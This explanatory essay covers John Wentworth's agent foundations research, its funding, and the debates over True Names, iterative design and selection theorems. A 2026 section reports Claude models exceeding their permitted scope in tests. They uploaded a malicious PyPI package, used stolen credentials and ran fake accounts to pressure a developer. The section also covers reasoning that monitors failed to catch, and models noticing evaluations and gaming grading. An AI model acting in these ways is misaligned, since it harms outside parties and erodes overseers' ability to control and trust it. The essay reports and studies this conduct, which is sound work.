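# John Wentworth's case for agent foundations and natural abstraction research

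## John Wentworth, his research plan and his funding

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. He works mainly in agent foundations, a branch of the field that seeks mathematical accounts of agents and their parts, such as goals, world models and abstraction. Most of his work is posted on the linked discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. His main collaborator, David Lorell, works with him on the mathematics of abstraction and co-wrote their 2025 paper on natural latents. Wentworth thinks trial and error alone won't reliably align powerful AI, and that researchers first need exact definitions of things they can now describe only loosely.

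Much practical alignment work doesn't rely on such definitions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Wentworth expects this to fail in very capable systems, because a high rating is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing hard for a proxy makes the two diverge.

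Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what the internal states of a trained network represent and do. Training sets billions of numbers in a network without labeling any of them, so anyone who wants to know whether the network has a concept such as honesty has to search for it.

An abstraction is a summary of a system that drops most detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. To check whether a bridge will hold a lorry, an engineer uses the lorry's weight and the bridge's load rating, and ignores the positions of the atoms. To make this idea precise, Wentworth uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, measured here in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable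 reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

Zero mutual information is a stricter condition than zero correlation because it requires the two variables to be independent. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and Y is X squared. Their correlation is zero, but knowing Y still narrows down X. If Y is 0, X must be 0, and if Y is 1, X must be −1 or 1. Their mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

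### The plan

Around the end of each year, Wentworth publishes a post on how he thinks alignment might go well. The fullest is *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), and in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) he reports that little has changed since. Under this plan, researchers would first clear up the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, well enough to build interpretability tools that keep working outside the cases they were developed on. They would use those tools to look through an AI's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal, then "Retarget the Search" toward it.

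That last step depends on a guess about how capable AI systems work inside. A conventional chess program has a search routine, which looks through possible moves, and a separate rule for scoring positions. If a programmer reverses the rule, the same routine plays to lose just as skillfully. Wentworth hopes that a capable trained network will similarly contain general machinery for finding ways to reach a goal, with the goal stored separately. Engineers could then find where the network represents its current goal and write in another one, using the network's own internal concepts, instead of having to train good aims into the system.

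The proposal shifts the difficulty from training the network to interpreting it, and it needs the network to hold a concept worth pointing at. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubts that it will. The commenter argues that concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to humans because of how human minds are built, and that an AI built differently may have no close equivalent. How people would revise their values as they learned and reflected more also seems to depend on human psychology. Engineers might therefore have to aim the AI at an indirect description, roughly "whatever people would want after enough reflection", but the commenter sees little reason for an AI to form that concept unprompted. This objection doesn't affect the interpretability work, but it does show that the plan calls for a good target without specifying one.

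Wentworth calls this route his median happy trajectory, but he does not rely on it alone. He says that he chooses research problems by looking for "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that block many different plans at once. He compares this to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. A researcher then could not know which design would work, but could be fairly sure that quick prototyping and ways of visualizing fields and charge densities would help with almost any of them. A bottleneck common to all the plans one can think of is also more likely to turn up in the plan that is eventually used.

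He believes that abstraction is such a bottleneck, and *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes how two quite different lines of research run into it. One is interpretability. Suppose a researcher tries to retarget a network by editing components that seem to stand for particular concepts, using a technique like ROME, which changes what a language model treats as fact by making small edits to its weight matrices. In practice such components turn out to be "polysemantic", meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, and the edits are unreliable.

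Wentworth argues that the researcher went wrong by choosing a unit that was easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activity, and assuming that the network's concepts come in that unit. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", meaning that how a system divides into parts is a fact to discover. A translation also requires someone to express the human concept precisely enough, ideally in mathematics, to check that the network's concept matches it.

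The other line is embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Wentworth wants a test that could detect whether anything in a low-level physics simulation, such as a bacterium, robustly makes copies of itself. No copy will match atom for atom, so the test needs a criterion for when one thing counts as a copy of another. He thinks finding that criterion is about 80 percent of the problem, and it is a question about abstraction because it depends on which details matter.

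The same question comes up in both examples, but they don't show that every promising plan must answer it, and Wentworth says he does not expect one post to address most readers' doubts. He also grants that abstraction is no obstacle for some plans, half a dozen of which he lists under "Dumb Ideas" and argues fail for other reasons. The claim that abstraction is a shared bottleneck therefore depends on those arguments, and a reader who thinks one of the dismissed plans could work has much less reason to put abstraction first.

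Wentworth doesn't expect a short timeline to change his priorities. If powerful AI arrives soon, researchers will have to hand some of the work to AI systems, but he thinks people will still need enough understanding to tell real progress from "slop", so he plans to keep working on foundations until very late. After two years spent mostly on natural latents, he and Lorell began looking in 2025 for the next result to build on, a search he describes as wide open. One approach is to start from physical systems and work out which summaries suit them. The other is to start from trained networks and study how patterns in the data end up stored there.

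### Grants

Most of the recorded money came through the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking fund within EA Funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grant recommendations for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

- November 2019: $30,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), to build a theory of abstraction for embedded agency, using real-world systems for quick feedback.
- April 2021: $35,000, listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds learn the same summaries of the world.
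- Second half of 2021: $50,000 for six months of general research. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues recommended this grant to a private funder, because such open-ended work might have strayed outside what their charity could support.
- September 2022: $180,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for a year's research on applications of natural abstraction, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*.
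- 2023: about $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a figure that comes from an aggregator of grant records.
- 2025: $258,000 from Tallinn, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Wentworth had already been awarded $200,000 as a "Speculation Grant", which the fund makes before a round is complete.

These grants total about $753,000 over six years. Lorell received a separate recommendation of $230,000 in the 2025 round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund scheduled its next main recommendations for September 2026.

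Pay policy, as well as rising confidence, probably contributed to the jump between 2021 and 2022. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he had been setting stipends at 30 percent below industry pay. The 2023 grant came in a leaner period. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, give an acceptance rate of 19.3 percent for those eleven months, down from 37.4 percent in the previous sixteen.

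The Long-Term Future Fund has also paid other people to work on Wentworth's research problems. In late 2021 it gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with him. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka wrote that he had little information on Eziz but thought that having more people work with Wentworth was a good bet. In September 2022 the fund gave two researchers $26,342 to study modularity as a subproblem of selection theorems, another strand of Wentworth's research.

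### Why the Long-Term Future Fund backed him

The 2021 grant was small, but the reasons for it are the most detailed on record. Four of the fund's six managers gave it the highest possible score, a fifth gave it a lower score, and the sixth gave none. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager that round, wrote the case for it. He thought a better grasp of abstraction would help researchers understand how models work internally. He also wanted to know whether Wentworth's post "Alignment By Default" was right that a trained model might learn human concepts without special effort, though he did not expect the funded work to change his view much.

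Hubinger added that he would have supported the grant even if the project had not excited him. He argued that researchers who have shown they can do good work should have "a sort of tenure" so that they feel free to follow ideas others doubt. He made the same argument in the same report for a grant connected with Michael Cohen, whose line of work he viewed with mixed feelings. Habryka reasoned similarly about Alexander Turner in 2023. He disagreed with Turner's research directions but still counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years.

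Other managers were warier of people who work alone for long periods. Discussing a grant to Adam Shimi in the Long-Term Future Fund report, Adam Gleave said he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi's PhD, roughly weekly hour of mentoring from Hubinger, and wish to join an organization eventually reassured him. Daniel Eth, writing about Tegan McCaslin, thought the biggest danger was that a lone researcher's work would drift from the field's real concerns and end up with negligible value. Eth also worried about weak feedback and good work going unnoticed, and suggested publishing more intermediate results.

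Wentworth does well on some of these points, since he publishes frequently, readers argue with him in the comments, and he has had an apprentice and a long-standing co-author. Eth's main worry is harder to answer, because most people who comment on agent foundations posts already find the subject worthwhile. Tenure does not help here either, because it protects researchers with unproductive ideas as much as those with good ideas that funders have wrongly lost faith in.

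Much therefore depends on who vouched for the track record. Hubinger cited his own high opinion and those of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main institution in agent foundations, and Hubinger called its researchers a good reference class for judging such work. Few people elsewhere could have assessed the mathematics, so it made sense to ask them. But their approval is mainly evidence that Wentworth does good agent foundations research. It is weaker evidence that such research helps to align AI, because people who had built careers on that assumption could hardly be neutral about it. Hubinger was the only MIRI employee among the six managers, so at least three of the four top scores came from outside MIRI, though it is unclear how far those managers formed their own view of the work.

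The circle of referees has stayed fairly small. A strong reference from Wentworth helped persuade the fund manager in charge to back a team working on ways to detect dishonesty in AI systems. In the 2025 round, two of the six evaluators on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main track were Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI. However, the main track accounted for $108,000 of the funding recommended for Wentworth, and a separate panel with no publicly named MIRI member accounted for $120,000. That is somewhat better evidence of wider support than anything in the 2021 report.

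### Wentworth on where the field puts its effort

Wentworth thinks that funders and researchers mostly back the wrong problems. In "The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It", a December 2024 post, he compares the field to a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He argues that most researchers pick problems on which they can make visible progress and avoid the ones survival depends on. He attributes this largely to selection. People who attack the hard problems tend to produce few results, and they leave or move to something easier, while easier problems yield results that attract money and recruits. He would recruit people with deeper technical training, of the kind physics provides, who can make progress on a problem that nobody has yet framed properly. On this account, Hubinger's "tenure" is a sensible remedy because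 it pays people to keep working on problems where results come slowly.

One can accept this account of incentives and still reject the conclusion. Tractable problems attract researchers partly because researchers can tell when they are wrong, and someone who works without that check can spend years on research that leads nowhere. The commenter who questioned the plan's choice of target makes a similar criticism of Wentworth's own research, saying that Wentworth goes straight from a few examples to a general theory, as Francis Bacon accused the Aristotelians of doing. The commenter thinks he should study many particular concepts closely and generalize slowly, but admits to not having followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024.

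Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that if abstractions are natural, ordinary physical systems are full of them, so he can get feedback by checking his mathematics against those systems. Such checks can catch a definition that fails for a gas or an electronic circuit, but they cannot show whether a definition that passes will help anyone find a goal inside a neural network, and his plan depends on that step.

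## Two arguments for foundational research

Wentworth made his general case in two 2022 essays. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he argues that aligning a powerful AI requires exact definitions. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* he argues against relying on iterative design, which means repeatedly trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Someone could accept that trial and error will fail and still doubt that mathematics will do any better.

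### Proxies and True Names

Wentworth wrote *Why Agent Foundations?* for newcomers who wonder why capable people spend their time on questions that sound like philosophy. He warns that it "mostly fails". It gives the abstract reasons, but he thinks the intuitions come from following the many paths by which researchers arrive at these questions. The abstract reasons amount to five premises:

1. Training an AI on human labels of good and bad gives it a proxy for what people want.
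2. Strong optimization breaks proxies.
3. Some mathematical definitions do not break under strong optimization.
4. Aligning a powerful AI requires such definitions of goals, optimizers and related notions.
5. Without those definitions, people are unlikely to succeed by accident.

Training on labels can go wrong in two ways, and in both the results look fine at first. Raters sometimes call a bad outcome good, and training then favors whatever looks good to them. Even with perfect labels, a system may learn a goal that matches the labels only in the training environment. Wentworth compares this second failure to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans who use condoms.

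The second premise is Goodhart's Law, which says that a proxy for something valued stops being a good proxy once it is optimized for. Wentworth illustrates it with the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, then nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. For an AI trained on human approval, the extreme case is his "Potemkin village world", designed to look wonderful with nothing behind the facade. A proxy fails more badly the worse it was to begin with and the harder something optimizes for it, and Wentworth expects powerful AI to optimize very hard.

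Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure is an imperfect proxy and that Goodhart's Law always applies. His counterexample is a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary later uses more complicated statistics to extract information from it. If the designers had required zero mutual information instead, no analysis of the leak could have revealed anything about the signals inside.

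The earlier example of a variable and its square shows how much information can leak without any correlation. Let the internal signal be X, again −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the leak Y be X squared. X and XY, which equals X cubed, both average 0, so the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], is 0 and the device passes the correlation test. Before seeing the leak, the adversary's uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Y is 0 one time in three, and the adversary then knows X exactly. Otherwise Y is 1, which leaves two equally likely values and 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit, so the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.667, or about 0.92 bits, which is more than half of the information in X.

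If the mutual information were zero, the probabilities for X would be the same whatever Y was, so nothing computed from Y could help anyone infer X. Wentworth calls a mathematical definition like this a True Name, meaning that it still fits the concept under strong optimization. The guarantee covers only the signals in the calculation, so an adversary could still measure the device's power use or bribe an engineer. Mutual information also doesn't reflect how much computation it takes to recover a secret, so a secret counts as leaked even if a one-way function makes it infeasible to recover.

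Alignment would need True Names for much harder concepts. To deal with bad labels, Wentworth would like one for human values, "insofar as such a thing exists", or for a "pointer" from which a system could work them out. Another candidate is corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. To deal with goals that go wrong outside training, he wants definitions of optimizer and goal that would let researchers check a trained system for unintended goals. Each of these concepts leads to others, such as world models, counterfactuals and abstraction.

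Secrecy was an easy case, though, because everyone already agreed on what it means for an adversary to learn nothing, and the mathematics could be checked against that. People disagree about values and change their minds about them on reflection, so a definition of human values could be exact, hold up under any amount of optimization, and still define the wrong thing. A pointer avoids writing the values down, but someone still has to establish that it refers to the right values.

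Agency may be easier to define, because researchers can compare many systems that seem to have it. But a critic commenting on Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), a defense of the field, notes that people resemble ideal agents in some ways and not in others. The critic also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first minds that humans build to be a tangle with no clearly separate goal. If Soares is right, researchers could have a perfect definition of a goal and still find nothing in the network that fits it. The plan to retarget the network's search would then fail too.

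Wentworth raises the best counterexamples to the fifth premise. Competition and reputation solved the nail problem long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key only once, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results, and that a failed attempt at alignment may look like a success until it is too late. This is a good reason not to rely on luck, but it doesn't show that succeeding by luck is unlikely. Wentworth says there is plenty of evidence for that stronger claim but leaves the evidence for another post.

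### Where trial and error fails

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that if people can see an AI's faults and fix them, they probably survive, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those where iterative design fails. Wentworth concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should generally work on those worlds. Two reasons for failure were already familiar: a sudden jump in capabilities, which leaves only one try, and an AI that behaves well to deceive its testers. Most of the essay is about failures that require neither.

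Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hides problems. He compares it to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. Similarly, human raters consistently overlook some kinds of mistakes, so training on their ratings favors outputs with mistakes of those kinds. This can happen even if the model is not very capable and does not intend to hide anything. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment strategy he knows of that actively makes problems harder to see.

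The mechanism is plausible, but the charge is overstated. Training on ratings hides faults from the raters, but users, outside testers and researchers who study a model's internals can still find some of them. Nor is the risk unique to RLHF. It arises whenever developers train a system until a detector stops flagging problems, and Wentworth himself expects AI companies to train away the visible signs of a problem without fixing its cause. He also considers the objection that organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century technology.

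People may also not know what to ask. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. The design works and spreads around the world, but it can easily be turned into a bomb, which nobody thought to ask about. Asking an AI for the right questions doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little to judge between them, even if they debate.

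Wentworth's historical example is leaded gasoline. It made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have shown the damage, which took decades of large-scale use to appear. People eventually found the problem, so the example shows only that feedback can be slow. That is enough for his argument if an AI could do irreversible harm in the meantime.

Wentworth considers the last failure the most fundamental, and he takes it from Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent RLHF. Trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but not ways to help him decide whether to vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. It is also easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make people feel certain than to make them better informed. Wentworth argues that engineers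 in most fields know what they want, but that in alignment, working that out is a central part of the problem.

Even if most of the extinction risk lies in worlds where iteration fails, work aimed at worlds where it succeeds may reduce the total risk more. Suppose that iteration works in 70 percent of possible worlds, where humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving, and fails in the other 30 percent, where the chance is 10 percent. The first group then contributes 3.5 percentage points (0.7 × 0.05) to the probability of extinction, and the second contributes 27 (0.3 × 0.9), or about 89 percent of the total. But a one-point gain in the first group's chance of survival raises the overall chance by 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the same gain in the second. Work on the second group therefore does more good only if it raises survival there more than about 2.3 times as much as the same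 effort would in the first.

Wentworth's argument still has some force, because even perfect work on the better worlds could add at most 3.5 points. But the conclusion depends on how much progress is possible in the worse worlds. One commenter made this point and added that technical fields usually advance by iteration, which is a reason to expect less from other methods.

The same reader objected that iteration can work to varying degrees. Feedback varies in speed and clarity, and researchers can sometimes restate a problem to get more of it. A reply agreed that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is a main approach, and that interpretability is valuable for this reason. If so, better instruments might make iteration work without a theory of agency. Neither essay shows that theory would solve the problem. Someone who doesn't know which question to ask about a fusion generator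 may also not know which property to define.

Max Harms, who proposes building AI to be corrigible above all else, replied to Wentworth in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms agrees that iterating toward a fully corrigible AI would probably fail, but denies that anyone can know it will. He imagines a system equivalent to a thousand very clever people, trained to be roughly corrigible, with readable reasoning and a large staff studying its internals and setting traps for it. He groups the failures Wentworth describes into three kinds and estimates a 25 percent chance of disaster from a jump in capabilities, 50 percent from deception and 70 percent from confusion about the goal. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. If they tend to occur together, the chance of success is higher and could reach 30 percent.

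Wentworth replies in the comments that training on outputs puts no direct pressure on how a system thinks. It can reward reports that sound like an honest search for bad motives, whether or not any search took place, and faking the report may be easier than searching. Harms compares this to teaching algebra, where a teacher can't see understanding directly but can still get evidence of it from harder questions and essays. Wentworth thinks people who rely on such indirect evidence are, in practice, usually wrong about what they are measuring and would do better to ignore that evidence.

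That strict rule could undermine his own research. When he checks a definition of abstraction against a gas or a circuit, he too is using something he can observe as evidence about whether the definition will work inside an advanced AI, which he can't observe.

### Whether agent foundations needs experiments

Altair's 2025 post started a long argument about method. He struggles to see how experiments would be relevant to his work, and compares being asked about them to being asked why he hasn't "soldered up a prototype". Powerful agents don't exist yet, would be too dangerous to build as an experiment, and in his view differ from current models in the respects he studies. Researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what follows from them. Altair takes as his model computability theory, the study of what machines can compute in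 principle. He doubts that experiments helped Alan Turing with his 1936 paper, and thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have developed much of the theory without knowing about transistors.

The critic who commented on Altair's post replies that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat mathematical form. People remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that didn't. The critic adds that researchers can test their ideas on two kinds of partial agent, humans and current AI models, and that they have little reason to trust a theory about future systems if it doesn't apply to either. Another commenter defends the record of abstract thought, citing information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's work on simultaneity. The critic answers that physicists kept such theories because experiments later confirmed them.

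The dispute continued in June 2026, when one participant argued that there is no coherent middle position in which agent foundations merely "needs more empirical grounding". In this view, either agency has a self-contained theory, as computation does, and experiments only help to apply it, or it has none and the experiments belong to some other field. But nobody yet knows which is true, and experiments could help to find out. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), a post still under revision, complains that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, yet nobody has shown in a principled way that the goal is out of reach.

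Wentworth's position is less vulnerable than Altair's to the critic's demand for contact with real systems. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he says that the "acid test" of a True Name is to show, "both empirically and mathematically", that systems which satisfy the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. He therefore already accepts the critic's demand, at least in principle, and it is fair to judge his research by it.

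### Evidence from 2026

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let the models continue, and that they had acted recklessly.

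Much of this fits Wentworth's 2022 essay. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Nobody had thought to try an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. A monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated, much as the medieval lord might accept the wrong adviser's story.

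But the assessment is also an example of iterative design. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, added new tests and rebuilt the situation to try on later models. In the rebuilt exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Wentworth had predicted that RLHF would make a catastrophic error far more likely to come without warning signs, but these incidents were warnings, and people acted on them. Anthropic found no single cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training, so the incidents are weak evidence that feedback training hid the fault.

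The meaning of the drop from 80 to 30 percent is less clear. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which in this case was true. A similar doubt applies to a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If training is the reason, iteration fixed a problem,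 but if awareness is the reason, iteration may only have hidden it, as Wentworth feared.

Christiano used the fake accounts as an example in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* the concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested. Christiano added that they already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator wants.

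This comes close to Wentworth's charge against RLHF, and it carries more weight because Christiano helped invent the method. The example fits imperfectly because the model was deceiving a developer to complete a task, not winning over a rater. Christiano also doesn't reach Wentworth's conclusion. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he expects better grading and fixes for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems themselves will find the solution.

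The good behavior of current models is compatible with either view. Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

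*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, relied only on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

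## Selection theorems and the natural abstraction hypothesis

Retargeting a network only works if the network contains something that acts as a separate goal. Wentworth hopes to predict whether it will by proving selection theorems, results showing that systems under a given selection pressure will have a given property. The pressure could be natural selection, competition for profit or neural network training. In *Selection Theorems* (2021) he asks for theorems about the "type signature" of agents, meaning what parts an agent has, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. For example, he notes that organisms that can't move don't usually develop brains, and wonders whether someone could turn that into a general theorem.

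Such a theorem can prove, without mentioning selection, that any system lacking the property does worse than some alternative. The assumption is that evolution or training will tend to find that alternative.

### Coherence theorems and the dispute over markets

Wentworth's main example is a family of results called coherence theorems. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap they like. They start with an apple, pay to swap it for a cherry, pay to swap that for a banana, and pay again to get the apple back. They are now back where they started but three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat this forever. If their preferences contain no such cycle and rank every pair of options, one can number the options from worst to best, and those numbers are a utility function. In versions of the argument that include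 bets, the conclusion is that a system with no exploitable weakness behaves as if it assigned probabilities and maximized expected utility.

The words "as if" matter for Wentworth's plan because the theorems concern behavior. A giant table of stored responses could satisfy them without containing a goal that anyone could find and edit. Wentworth thinks neither the theorems' assumptions nor their conclusions quite fit real agents.

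In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he had already attacked the assumption that preferences rank every pair of options. He imagines a two-member committee that chooses a pizza and changes its order only by unanimous vote. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. Nobody can take its money by leading it through a cycle of trades, but no utility function over toppings describes its choices.

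Markets have the same feature. Suppose Alice's utility is log₁₀ p + ½ log₁₀ m, where p and m are how many peppers and mushrooms she has, and Bob's is the reverse. The market holds 1,000 of each in total. If Alice owns nearly everything, one more pepper is worth about twice as much to her as one more mushroom, so the market will give up a mushroom for a pepper. If Bob owns nearly everything, the market will make only the opposite trade. The totals are the same in both cases, so no single utility function over the totals can explain both choices. Economists say such a market has no representative agent.

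Wentworth concluded that a committee or market is often a better model of a capable system than a single agent, and suggested that humans are committees. Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed, using an example with two offers. In the first, Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, so Alice refuses. In the second, Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, so Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, each would have gained $2. Soares argued that sufficiently capable traders would avoid this outcome by accepting both offers or compensating each other privately. If private payments were impossible, they could agree beforehand to accept whichever offer came.

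*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) reconstructs the conversation in Soares's own words, and Wentworth told Soares that it did not importantly misrepresent his views. In the dialogue, Wentworth admits that the point is "something of an update" and notes that it relies on side deals at prices other than the market's. He falls back on the narrower claim that the market model may still describe many real systems, including people, because the pancreas and the thalamus do not negotiate side deals over energy, and neither do the parts of a bacterium. Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up certain gains, but doubts that this matters much for alignment.

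In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with Lorell, Wentworth said Soares had convinced him that his 2019 argument was wrong. Their example is again a shared pizza. John's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and David's are 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, they stay with mushroom, because John vetoes the first step and David vetoes the second. They can both gain by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell infer that systems with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to close them and become utility maximizers.

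This matters for safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using such gaps to build an AI that does not resist being shut down. If capable systems close the gaps, the proposal fails. But Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offers theorems about agents that keep the gaps and calls Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion false. The program's simplest example has thus produced an argument, a retraction and a challenge to the retraction. The participants mostly disagree about what deals the parts of a system can make and how far ahead they plan. Theorems can only assume answers to those questions, so researchers would have to study actual AI systems to find out which assumptions fit them.

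### Theorems about world models

Later results have been firmer, though they concern what agents know and not what they want. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an observer can reconstruct a model of the environment from a sufficiently capable agent's choices. For example, a door might open on 70 percent of pushes. The agent must bet on whether it will open more than k times in the next 100 pushes, and then make those pushes. A competent agent switches its bet when k is around 70, so an observer who varies k can estimate the probability from the agent's choices without looking inside the agent.

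If P is the true probability of some transition, the estimate is off by at most √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))). Here n is the number of subgoals the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which it falls short of the best possible success rate. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Agents with longer plans therefore need more accurate knowledge. An agent that cares only about its next step may need none, and the researchers proved that one can learn nothing useful about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are optimal.

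Their proof covers agents that see the whole state of a finite, unchanging environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the requirements that agents see the whole state and never act at random. Agents that randomize still have to learn about their environment, although their choices give a less accurate picture of it.

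Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, cites Wentworth's program by name and requires good performance only on average, not on every task. One of Nayebi's theorems is about memory. Suppose two histories lead to the same current observation, but a certain event has an 80 percent chance after one and a 20 percent chance after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories has to bet the same way after both. If it always bets on the event, it succeeds 80 percent of the time after the first and 20 percent after the second, though 80 percent was achievable after both. On average it gets 62.5 percent of the achievable success, and random betting does no better. An agent that performs well on such bets must therefore remember the difference.

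A corollary comes close to a theorem about shared abstractions. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same family of tasks, and neither keeps any distinction the tasks don't require, then their memories are the same except for relabeling. Both conditions are strict. A large network may keep many details its tasks don't need, and the worrying case for alignment is an AI whose goals differ from ours. The relabeling could also be too complicated for anyone to work out. Nayebi says explicitly that tasks can force an agent to make a distinction only if they test it. None of these theorems shows that minds with different goals will divide up the world in the same way.

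### The natural abstraction hypothesis

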